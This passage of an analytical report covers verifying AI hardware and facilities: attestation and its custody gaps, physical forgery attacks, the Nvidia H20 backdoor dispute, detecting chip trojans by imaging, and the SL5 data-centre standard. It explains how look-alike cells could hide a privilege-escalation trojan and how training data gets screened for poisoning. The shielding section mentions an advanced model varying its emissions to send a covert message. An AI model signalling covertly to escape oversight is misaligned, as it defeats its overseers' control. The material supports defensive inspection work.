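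The consultants also described a threat for which they found no existing control. Confidential Space comes in a hardened version and a debugging version that people can log in to. The data's owner has to write an access rule that requires the hardened version. An owner who leaves out this condition could receive a genuine attestation and then release the data to a machine that somebody can log in to. Google's documentation mentions the requirement, but the consultants doubted that every reader would see why it matters.

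Pey and colleagues concluded that the system "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". This conclusion applies to a setup in which Intel's service verifies the attestation and Amazon's cloud stores the data. The Gemini pilot used Google's own verification service, so AVERI did not get this benefit. Even in the setup with Intel, "eliminates" is a bit strong, because Intel compares the attestation with reference values that Google supplies and signs. The consultants considered the risk of an insider tampering with those values, and recommended that Google require several people to approve any change.

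TDX itself was out of scope, as AMD's equivalent was in the review of Private AI Compute. The scope also lists no accelerator, although the Gemini pilot later depended on one.

### Memory, code and custody

People who say that an enclave (also called a TEE) has been "verified" may mean any of three things. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes them. The essay is about blockchain networks, where strangers contribute machines, but the distinction applies equally to AI.

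| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evaluators had in the Gemini pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The memory is shielded | The chipmaker's design and its signature on the attestation | Intel's and Nvidia's standard protections |
| The code is the approved code | Fingerprints in the attestation, compared with source code | Fingerprints, but some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or rebuild |
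| The machine is in trustworthy hands | A statement from someone who knows where the machine is and who controls it | Google's word |

A standard attestation supports the claims about memory and code, but not the claim about custody. In 2025 researchers showed that a low-cost physical attack on a server can yield keys for forging attestations. Many people had assumed that attestation also covered custody, because a machine whose keys were safe would produce reliable attestations wherever it was kept. *TEE.fail*, a notice from Georgia Tech, describes the promise behind this assumption, which is that enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia should protect data even from an attacker who controls all of a machine's software.

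According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD replied that such access lies outside the threats their products are meant to stop. Intel did not register the problem as a vulnerability and cannot fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. AMD planned no firmware update. The essay doesn't give Nvidia's position. Intel's and AMD's replies are consistent with what they had promised, but customers who rely on attestation still have a problem that patches won't fix for as long as the hardware stays in use.

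This undercuts the security argument for the Gemini pilot. A cloud operator has physical access to its own machines, so it may be able to break an enclave's guarantees without the chipmaker's help, although Trask and colleagues write that the two would have to collude. There is no sign that Google did this, and it would have taken far more effort than a few benchmark questions were worth. Still, AVERI could rely only on a claim about custody, namely that Google had no good reason to interfere with its own server.

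A forged report is more dangerous for weights than for test questions, because an evaluator whose questions leak can at least write new ones. If an attacker can forge the report, the AI company sends the key that decrypts its weights to a machine the attacker controls and sees nothing unusual.

A government might also force two companies to cooperate. The essay suggests that US national security letters, which come with a gag order, could force a cloud operator to give access and a chipmaker to hand over keys. It acknowledges that part of this is speculation, and the letters are a doubtful example because they demand records. But the concern doesn't depend on these letters. If the operator and the chipmaker answer to the same government, their independence from each other protects a customer less than it seems to.

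If several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But every operator that holds a copy of the weights is another place from which someone can steal them.

The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on enclaves at Google until 2025. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to treat the operator as a complete outsider, because no layer of security has ever been perfect. On this view, enclaves are useful because they make it too expensive to force an operator to disclose customers' data. This aim is sensible but much more modest than the word "cryptographic" in Google's announcement might suggest. It leaves the data centre's guards, locks and procedures to protect the machine physically.

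### Who will sign for the machine

Cloud companies differ in what they are willing to sign. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, apparently written in the first half of 2026, compares the three largest.

An attestation from an ordinary confidential machine at Google contains no Google signature showing that the machine is in a Google building. The same firmware on a suitable machine elsewhere would produce a report that looks the same. Microsoft does add a signature that ties the machine to its cloud, but the hardware report underneath covers Microsoft's software layer and not the customer's operating system. Amazon's Nitro system puts everything under a single Amazon signature. That signature is easy to check, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's enclaves do, and the customer has to trust Amazon.

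Confidential Space is an exception at Google because Google signs its tokens, and according to the essay, such a token can serve as the missing statement about custody. Trask and colleagues count Google's signature among the pilot's shortcomings. Both views make sense because the signature helps against some threats but not others. It is useful to a company worried about a stranger running a fake server, but AVERI needed protection from Google itself, so a statement that Google held the machine didn't help.

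Intel is working on a standard form for such statements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, write that customers cannot learn from attestation alone whether a machine belongs to the cloud company that claims to host their work. Under their proposal, the owner or another party signs a short file that links one machine's identity number to the owner's name. The customer's verification software compares that number with the one in the attestation. If the numbers match, the software reports the owner's name, and the customer decides whether to trust that owner.

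This would help considerably against forgery. An attacker with a server in a garage could no longer pass it off as part of a large cloud, because no cloud company would have signed for it. The attacker would need access to a machine that a trusted owner had signed for, and guards and badge readers protect those machines. An owner who suspects tampering can also reset the machine. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the reset gives the machine a new identity number and the old statements stop working.

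But the file records only an owner, not which building the machine is in, who can enter the room, or whether anyone has opened the case. It can also go out of date. Bronk and colleagues require an expiry date because the format has no built-in way to withdraw a statement. They advise owners to keep the period short, but Intel's tool uses five years by default. If an owner sells a server after one year and nobody resets it, the statement could remain valid for another four.

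The scheme was far from routine use in late 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a forum post from about May by the Intel moderator Benny_Intel, announced the first version of the tool, which could read out identity numbers; producing the signed statements was to come later. The proposal of July 2026 is a draft, labelled work in progress, that expires in January 2027. When the Ritual engineer wrote, AMD had announced nothing equivalent, and Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestations to its own machines, but it was not certain to use Intel's format.

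All this assumes that the customer trusts the owner. Proof of Cloud, a joint effort of several blockchain projects, instead relies on witnesses who confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control, and it plans to record this in a public register. According to the essay, only this basic level was working. The project had designed a second level with cryptographic checks and a third with continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither, and outsiders could not yet search the register. The witnesses also have to check processors one at a time, which may be feasible for a network of a few hundred servers but is hard to imagine for a large AI data centre.

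Richardson (2025), in *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements*, argues for human witnesses because a device may be unable to detect the colour of its own case, its place in the cabinet or the electrical circuit that feeds it. Somebody has to inspect these things in person and sign a statement. Richardson's draft standard for such statements lapsed in October 2025.

### What an inspector has to establish on site

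An inspector first has to confirm that the signed report came from the server in the room, because that server could forward requests to a different machine and relay its answers. To rule this out, the inspector could disconnect the server from the network, plug in a laptop, send a fresh random number and check whether the server still returns a valid report with the expected identity number. This takes a few minutes per machine and has to be done on site.

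The inspector then needs to know the machine's history. A server may look untouched even though someone copied its keys before it reached the building, and tamper-evident seals help only once somebody has applied them. The inspector therefore has to trace custody back to when the machine got its keys, through the factory, the shipping company and every repair, or else start afresh. Intel's reset might allow a fresh start. The owner would reset the machine in front of the inspector, who would note the new identity number and seal the case immediately. Nobody seems to have tried this as an inspection procedure, and it would not protect against a chip that the maker itself had altered.

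Custody also has to continue after the visit. The inspector should find out who can enter the room, whether anyone can work on a machine alone, where broken parts go and what the cameras cover. A technician with a legitimate repair order may be a more likely threat than a burglar. The next inspector can compare the seals and identity numbers with the earlier record and ask about every machine that has moved since.

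The inspector must be independent of whoever the customer is worried about. A cloud company's employee can confirm that a server is in the right cabinet, but this adds little to the company's signature. Intel's draft allows someone other than the owner to sign and recommends that the software show the customer both names. An outside inspector could probably use the same format to vouch for a machine.

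A hall with 50,000 accelerators is too large for anyone to check every machine by hand. An inspector would have to test a sample of identity numbers and otherwise rely on sealed racks, few doors and a complete record of who entered. The customer would still have to rely on attestation to know what code is running, because the inspector can't tell by looking at a server.

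## Inspecting AI chips and the sites that make them

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and an inspector in a data centre can't see whether the maker added anything hidden to that chip. China's internet regulator raised this concern about an Nvidia product in the summer of 2025. Nvidia denied the accusation, and as far as the public record shows, neither side gave technical evidence.

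### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is an AI accelerator that Nvidia developed for China after the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in late 2023. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the Trump administration banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia. According to TRT World (2025), the CAC said American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It also pointed to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location.

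Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials". Chinese law does not typically treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), so the CAC was still asking questions and had not announced a finding.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It expanded on this in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that a secret backdoor would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a decent argument against building a backdoor, but it is not evidence about whether the H20 has one.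 Nvidia also cited internal testing and "independent validation", but did not name a publicly available review.

Chinese state media later called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe". *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that China was reviewing the security of Nvidia's processors while urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. No technical conclusion from the review seems to have been made public.

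By May 2026 the argument was about the H200, a more powerful chip. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy it but that Nvidia had not delivered any. The chips had to pass through US territory so that the government could collect a quarter of the revenue, and officials in Beijing worried that someone might tamper with them on the way. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing in China.

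### What would count as proof

The CAC has an easier task than Nvidia. It could settle the matter by sending a signal that shuts down an H20, if other laboratories could repeat the result. Nvidia would have to show that no such signal exists, which testing can't do. If the chip shut down on receiving one secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers every second would need around 10^22 years to try all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possibilities.

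The two sides would also have to agree on what they are looking for. Whoever holds the maker's signing key could write a firmware update that turns the chip off, and secure boot would accept it, though the chip's owner would still have to install it. Nvidia distinguishes optional software that the user controls, such as the remote-wipe function on a phone, from a kill switch in the hardware. That distinction is sensible for an engineer, but a regulator worried about a hostile government may not care much which of the two disables the chip.

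It also matters who is suspected of adding the hidden function. Nvidia's engineers could have put it in the design or could add it later through firmware. Someone at the factory could alter the design before production, or someone in a warehouse could modify finished chips. China's complaint about the H20 concerned Nvidia itself, while the worry about the H200 is what happens to chips in transit. An inspection that would help with one concern may be useless for the other.

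### Visiting the designers and factories

Common Criteria is an international framework under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. Its methodology requires evaluators to examine how the developer protects its sites, but lets them decide how much protection is enough. SOG-IS, a group of European government agencies, worked with smart card makers and laboratories to define a minimum. The group's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2020) still had "trial use" status. The EU's own certification scheme then adopted the requirements in *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

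Both versions apply to smart cards and similar devices, so they don't oblige the maker of an AI accelerator to admit inspectors. They are still useful here because they spell out what inspectors look for in a chip factory and assume a highly capable attacker.

The audit follows the product through every step until delivery. For a smart card chip, this includes software development, chip design, mask making (masks are the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), wafer production, testing and assembly. For larger devices with a protective case, the evaluator can skip many of the factories for ordinary components, but must visit the sites where engineers develop the device, where workers assemble it and check the incoming parts, and where it receives its first keys. An AI server has more in common with these devices than with a smart card. The key-loading site deserves particular attention,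 because a thief who copies a machine's keys there could later forge its attestations without entering the data centre.

The evaluator first reads the developer's security documents and draws up a checklist from the requirements. The Common Criteria methodology then calls for a site visit to check that people follow the documented procedures. For the building, ENISA requires at least two lines of defence: a detection layer, such as a fence with sensors, and a stop layer, such as a brick wall. The stop layer should delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive. If the wall would hold for eight minutes and the guards take ten, the site has a problem that may not be apparent from the documents. An inspector can find this out by setting off the alarm and timing the guards.

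In the typical solutions ENISA describes, the stop layer may be concrete or brick, including the ceiling and floor, or plasterboard reinforced with steel plate more than three millimetres thick. Welded grids cover the air ducts.

| Subject | What ENISA expects | How an inspector could check it on site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | The system logs every attempt, and the people who set access rights don't issue the badges | Try a badge on the wrong door, then ask for the log |
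| Critical material | Two authorised people are present for all access and all actions | Arrive during a night shift or a lunch break |
| Production steps | Workers apply only the planned processes, in the planned order, and document each one | Pick a batch and compare its record with the plan |
| Parts from untrusted sources | Staff inspect them if an altered part could compromise the product | Pick a recent delivery and ask who inspected it and how |
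| Scrap | The site can trace every piece until its destruction | Count the rejected chips and compare with the destruction record |

The rule about scrap matters because a rejected chip contains the same circuits as a good one, and an attacker can take it apart without time pressure. A typical site shreds its rejects so that every edge of every chip is cut three times, and films the process.

A developer may replace one measure with another if it can justify the change to the evaluator. This flexibility is reasonable because a design office and a wafer factory need different protection, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which measures are in place. Certification under ISO 27001, the common standard for managing information security, is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass.

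A site audit gives fairly good evidence about whether a burglar or a lone employee could alter a design or steal keys, but almost none about what the company does deliberately. If Nvidia's management had ordered a hidden shutdown function, its engineers could have designed it behind locked doors, working in pairs and keeping complete records, and the site would still have passed. A site audit would be more relevant to the H200, because it could cover a warehouse where the chips are stored before delivery. China would need US permission to send its own inspectors there, or would have to trust someone else's inspectors.

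### Reviewing firmware and chip designs

Someone independent has to read a chip's design to find a function that the designers put in on purpose. Large cloud companies had long hired consultants to audit the firmware of the devices they bought, but each kept the results to itself, so device makers went through similar audits repeatedly. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a Microsoft blog post, introduced a shared alternative called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Microsoft and Google had set it up with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open hardware designs for data centres.

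Approved security companies do the reviews. According to the Open Compute Project, the first were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. It named AMD, SK Hynix and Intel, but not Nvidia, as the first participating manufacturers.

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from NCC Group's side. The manufacturer hands over technical documents, circuit diagrams and board layouts, and gives the reviewers access to its engineers. The reviewers write or check a threat model, which lists the attacks that the device should withstand. The review itself can have up to three scopes, each building on the one before:

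- Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities that would let an attacker take over a single component, for example by reading the firmware's source code.
- Scope 2 looks at how components interact. In one device, NCC Group found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new enclave, so that one could be used to attack the other.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as fault injection, in which the tester disturbs a chip with an electrical or electromagnetic pulse at the right moment so that it skips a step.

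In recent work under scope 3, NCC Group tried to make a device's main chip skip its firmware check during secure boot, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. That finding would matter a great deal to anyone who relies on attestation, and a source code review alone might easily have missed it.

IOActive (2026) recommends going further for the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as the root of trust and the blocks that store long-term secrets. Ideally, reviewers would read the register-transfer level (RTL) code for these parts, in which engineers describe the circuits before software turns them into a physical layout. A shutdown function in the H20's hardware should appear in this code, though a reviewer might not recognise it, because a backdoor can look like a debugging feature or an honest mistake.

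After the review, the manufacturer gets a detailed confidential report and a chance to fix the problems. The public sees at most a signed short-form report. The review has no pass or fail result. Kondziela and colleagues stress that the manufacturer controls publication, so the short report is published only if it asks. The reviewers have some leverage, because they can refuse to issue the short report if the manufacturer withheld too much information. But when a device has no published report, a buyer can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or the maker disliked the result. Bryankel argues that S.A.F.E. removes the need to trust a single entity, but this is true only once a report exists.

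AMD was among the first companies to try a published short-form audit, for its Instinct MI300X accelerators, although Bryankel described this in 2023 as a prototype. NCC Group also reviewed the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source hardware root of trust, and published the full report. Publishing a full report is easier when the code is already public.

These reports could fill a gap in attestation, which identifies a device's firmware but doesn't assess its quality. If reviewers sign a report about a particular version, a customer's software can check that the device's fingerprint matches that version. Intel planned to demonstrate this at the programme's launch. Every update produces a new fingerprint, so the arrangement needs constant upkeep. Under S.A.F.E., reviewers can examine only the changes since the last approved version, which keeps the cost down.

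A full review of the H20's RTL code and firmware would be much better evidence than Nvidia's blog post. Beijing would still have doubts, because the reviewers would be Western consultants working with Nvidia's cooperation and the chips sold in China might not match the design they reviewed.

### Comparing finished chips with the design

Inspectors image silicon to address doubts of this second kind. They take a finished chip apart, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design files. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works, and they published the images and software in 2023.

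The team used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research, so it had both the chips and the original design files. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean finer circuits. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could alter the finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files instead. A "blue team" then had to find where the chips and files differed, without knowing what the changes were.

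A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one small logic operation, such as combining two signals. Filler cells, which have no function, occupy the spare space. The red team made ten changes per chip, for a total of 40 among 3.4 million cells. In some places it replaced a working cell in the design file with a filler cell, so that the real chip seemed to contain an extra working cell. In others it swapped one working cell for another.

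The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, took several thousand images, and stitched them together. Software then cut each cell out of the combined image. Working cells contain vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright spots, so a filler cell with bright spots was suspicious. To find exchanged cells, the software compared each cell with a reference image of its expected type.

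| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Exchanged cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. On that chip the software flagged 367 cells, of which only seven had been altered, so an analyst would have to check about fifty harmless cells for each altered one, even though false alarms were a tiny share of all cells. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, and at 28 nm a single speck can hide a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Puschner as saying the results justify "cautious optimism", and the researchers expected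 a clean room and better microscopes to help.

The result is hard to transfer to AI accelerators. The imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while the chip in an Nvidia H100 measures about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to cover it. It would probably take even longer, because the H100's circuits are several generations finer and would need sharper images. Specialised equipment or several microscopes would shorten the work. An inspector could also image only the root of trust and a few other sensitive blocks, but an attacker could then put the change somewhere else.

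Puschner and colleagues also assumed that tampering could happen only at the factory or in transport. If the designer adds a hidden function, it appears in both the design file and the chip, so comparing them finds nothing. To check the H20, Chinese inspectors would therefore need Nvidia's design files, enough time to understand them, and images to confirm that the chips match them. Nvidia would have to give its most valuable trade secrets to a government that is telling companies to buy from Nvidia's competitors, and it seems unlikely to agree to that for a chip it can barely sell.

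### Cells that look the same

In 2023 it was unclear whether poor images or the chips themselves had caused the three misses. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out. Their work covers the same four generations, so it adds nothing on finer processes, but it changes how to interpret the earlier result.

They scored how similar two types of cell look by laying one on top of the other and counting the vias that line up:

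similarity = matched vias / all vias in both cells

If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of these line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the vias can't be used to tell the cells apart. The team averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove dust and noise, then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, since an attacker could swap these without disturbing the layout.

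Most pairs were easy to distinguish. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. But the 28 nm chip had five pairs with a perfect score of 1, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none. Most of the look-alikes had opposite functions. At 28 nm, for example, some buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, had the same pattern of vias as inverters, which swap 1s and 0s.

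With the new method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 40 of the original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed. This offers inspectors only limited reassurance, because the original red team had chosen its changes at random, and an attacker who knows which cells look alike would choose those.

To show what such an attacker could do, the researchers laid out Ibex, an open-source processor core, as a complete chip design. Exchanging three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, was enough to make the core treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read protected memory, including cryptographic keys. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips, but the existing microscope images showed what nearly all of the cells would look like, and the exchange would not have been visible.

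This backdoor is crude. It is always on, so a tester who runs a program that should be refused access will notice that it gets in. A version that waits for a secret signal would need considerably more changes, each of which an inspector might spot. The researchers also limited their attacker to swapping cells from the standard library. A malicious factory could instead change the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary images may not show. More sensitive microscopy can reveal some of these differences, but its cost makes it impractical for a whole chip.

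Designers can find out which cells in a library are indistinguishable to an inspector and avoid them in sensitive products. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on the chip's area or speed. A designer can make inspection possible years in advance this way, but only if they want the inspection to work.

### How many chips to check

Even a perfect examination of one chip leaves open whether the others are the same. Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators and an inspector picks *n* of them at random. If a fraction *f* of the fleet is altered, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is approximately

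*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the fleet, or 1,000 chips, has been altered, 300 checks will find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If only ten chips have been altered, 300 checks will find one about 3% of the time, and the inspector would have to check nearly 26,000 chips to reach 95%. Ten altered chips would still be enough to fill a server, which often holds eight accelerators.

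These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector recognises only 70% of altered chips, the share of changes that the blue team found at 28 nm, the 95% chance falls to about 88%. If the attacker has used cells that look identical, the chance is zero however many chips the inspector examines. The sample also has to be random. The calculation can be worthless if the owner chooses the chips or learns the selection early enough to swap some.

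Destructive imaging ruins the chips it tests, so an inspector has to assume that the remaining chips resemble them. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues it currently needs a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging is not sharp enough. Imaging 300 large AI chips at the speed of the 2023 experiment would take one microscope about a thousand years.

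How much this matters depends on where the alteration happened. A factory prints chips from masks, so a change to the masks appears on every chip made from them. *f* is then close to 1 and a handful of samples is enough, unless the factory keeps a second set of masks for certain customers. Imaging is therefore best suited to catching a change that affects a whole production run. Random sampling is weakest against someone who tampers with only a few boxes of chips in a warehouse. A Chinese buyer checking whether H200s were altered during their detour through the US would probably learn more from sealed crates and an unbroken record of who handled them than from dissecting a few hundred chips.

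## Inspecting a data centre built to keep out states: the SL5 Standard

Even if a chip leaves the factory unaltered, its safety depends for years on the data centre's building, its cables and the people around it. The SL5 Standard, published as a preliminary draft (version 0.1) in March 2026, is probably the most detailed public plan for a data centre that could keep out a state. Nobody seems to have built a data centre to this standard yet, so there has been none to inspect. But the draft borrows heavily from the US rules for classified rooms, which include tests an inspector could use.

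### What the standard is for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the standard. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) put the group's size at around 40 people. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers among the participants, which is useful because much of the standard depends on chips that nobody sells yet. In the draft, the task force thanks the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

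An SL5 data centre has to stop attackers in RAND's top class, OC5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the protected network has no outside connections and can't serve customers. If the company also sells access to that model, it needs copies of the weights elsewhere, which an inspection of the SL5 site would not cover.

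The task force wants companies to have SL5 as an option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The web edition by Thiergart and colleagues lists 43 controls, or required safeguards, in ten families. They come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of safeguards, with added notes on how each one applies to AI. Some of the notes are detailed, but those for ten controls mostly refer to another NIST guide, on supply chains. SL5 also requires most of the ordinary safeguards from existing high-security rules, but the draft leaves their details to later versions, so a site could meet all 43 controls and still run out-of-date software.

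### The layout

All the protected equipment is in "Red Zones", which are hardened rooms with no windows unless a safety code requires one. The SL5 Network runs inside these rooms and can link several buildings, including offices. It contains the weight enclaves, the only systems that handle the weights directly. A weight enclave is a whole group of machines, unlike the enclaves that shield memory inside one computer. Each weight enclave must fit in a single building, and no network may connect two weight enclaves directly.

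The model is trained and run inside a weight enclave, where machines execute only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers can't type in code and try it out there, so they experiment in the wider SL5 Network, which has looser rules, and send requests to the model across the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues call the weight enclaves "air-gapped", which normally means having no network connection, but requests go in and answers come out. An inspector would do better to ask for a list of every connection than to rely on the label.

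Data from outside, such as training text, first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software screens it for poisoned examples and other attacks on AI models, and people review whatever the software flags or can't decide on. An inspector could plant known malicious files in the staging area and see how many get through. If none did, that would show only that the software can detect known attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

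### Walls, alarms and guards

The standard relies on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, for its building requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the detailed rules. A company applies only a subset of them, depending on whether it wants to stop just the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Two SL5 sites could therefore have rather different buildings, so an inspector has to ask which subset the company chose.

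The simplest wall in the government specification, Wall A, is three layers of plasterboard on studs. Wall B adds steel mesh fastened every six inches (15 centimetres) along each stud, and Wall C adds plywood. For a room in the US where secrets are kept outside a safe, the government accepts Wall A and a guard response within 15 minutes if the room has outer layers of protection, such as a fence with a controlled gate. Without those layers, it requires Wall B or C and a response within five minutes. Weights in running servers can't be kept in a safe, and the SL5 Standard makes no exception for outer layers, so the five-minute rule presumably applies to a data hall under the standard. The draft doesn't specify which wall the hall needs.

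The inspector can time the guards with an unannounced alarm, but also needs to know what sets the alarm off. For rooms abroad, the government counts on Walls B and C to hold for five minutes. If the only sensors are on the doors and inside the room, an intruder who cuts through the wall sets off no alarm until the hole is finished. By then the five minutes have passed, and the intruder is alone with the servers for the five more minutes the guards need to arrive. The wall helps only if something outside it, such as a sensor on the fence, detects the intruder first.

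An inspector can't see the mesh inside a finished wall, but can compare photographs from the construction with the plans. The inspector can also check the air ducts, where any opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) needs steel bars or a grille, and a hatch through which to see them. Data centres need far more cooling than offices, so there may be many ducts and pipes to check. None of these checks would reveal a listening device that a builder had sealed inside the wall. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center deals with that risk during construction, through a security plan, checks on workers and repeated site inspections. An inspector who arrives after construction can only read the records of those measures.

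The government's test for motion sensors is easy to copy. A tester takes four steps at one step per second, stops for three to five seconds, and takes four more. The tester repeats this all over the room and from different directions, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four consecutive tries. A door sensor must react before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. The site has to repeat the tests twice a year. More than one false alarm in 30 days requires a technical investigation, which is sensible because guards stop responding to an alarm that is often false. The walking test covers a normal walk at about 76 centimetres per second, so it doesn't show whether the sensor would detect someone crawling. It also doesn't address an employee who is allowed to switch the alarm off.

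### Doors and people

Every entrance to a Red Zone needs a small chamber with two doors that can't both be open at once, and sensors that detect when two people enter on one badge. An inspector can test the sensors by entering with a colleague on one badge, then test the doors by holding one open and trying to open the other.

The identity check is harder to test. Under government rules, an automated system may let in the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 attempts by people who should be refused, without a single success. That is impractical at a door, so the government accepts a written statement from the manufacturer.

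Only staff with the company's highest internal clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they must have a second authorised person with them. An inspector can check the entry and exit records for any minute in which exactly one person was inside. If there is none, nobody worked alone, but two people planning a theft together would leave the same records. Vetting is meant to guard against such collusion, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a state.

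The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones in Red Zones. The ban comes from a rule about video conferencing and is probably aimed at that, but taken literally it would also rule out security cameras. An inspector checking what happened during a repair would then have to rely on the account of the two people who did it.

### Shielding and cables

Computers give off weak radio signals, and someone with a sensitive receiver can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is processing. The US government calls this problem, and the defences against it, TEMPEST. The SL5 Standard requires shielding around the whole Red Zone, filtered power lines, and a second shield around the racks that process the most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues also justify the second shield on the unusual ground that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send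 a message.

The racks have to meet NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) or an equivalent. According to Thiergart and colleagues, this means weakening signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels. That divides their power by ten billion, so a one-watt signal inside the rack would come out as a tenth of a nanowatt. Classified rooms don't normally have this much shielding. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a guide in an engineering magazine, says that walls built to the ICD 705 recommendations don't provide it. Reaching the NSA figure takes a metal enclosure on all six sides, electrical filters, a special door and careful treatment of every opening, according to Part 2 of the guide.

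To test a rack's shielding, a technician puts a transmitter on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other, then compares the received signal with the signal received when nothing is in between. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a guide for US military construction, calls for tests of the welds, a search for leaks along the seams, a measurement of how much the whole enclosure weakens the signal, and a final test in service. The final test matters most for a data centre, and its result is valid only until the next repair. A rack that passes easily when empty may fail after someone drills a hole for a cooling pipe or the door seal wears out.

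Cables are less exotic but perhaps more important. In a classified room, they should enter through one opening where possible, and each one must be labelled or logged. Staff remove unused wires, or strip and ground them, and cap unused optical fibres. The inspector can count the fibres at the opening, compare the number with the records, and follow a few at random to the other end. An extra fibre would be a serious finding because it could bypass every other limit on the network.

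Traffic from a weight enclave that leaves the Red Zone has to run through hardened or alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Between buildings, the data must also pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. An inspector can record traffic between the two devices to confirm that the first one encrypts it, then cut the power to either and check that all traffic stops. However, devices from different suppliers may still contain the same chip or software library. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state.

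### Accelerators and their paperwork

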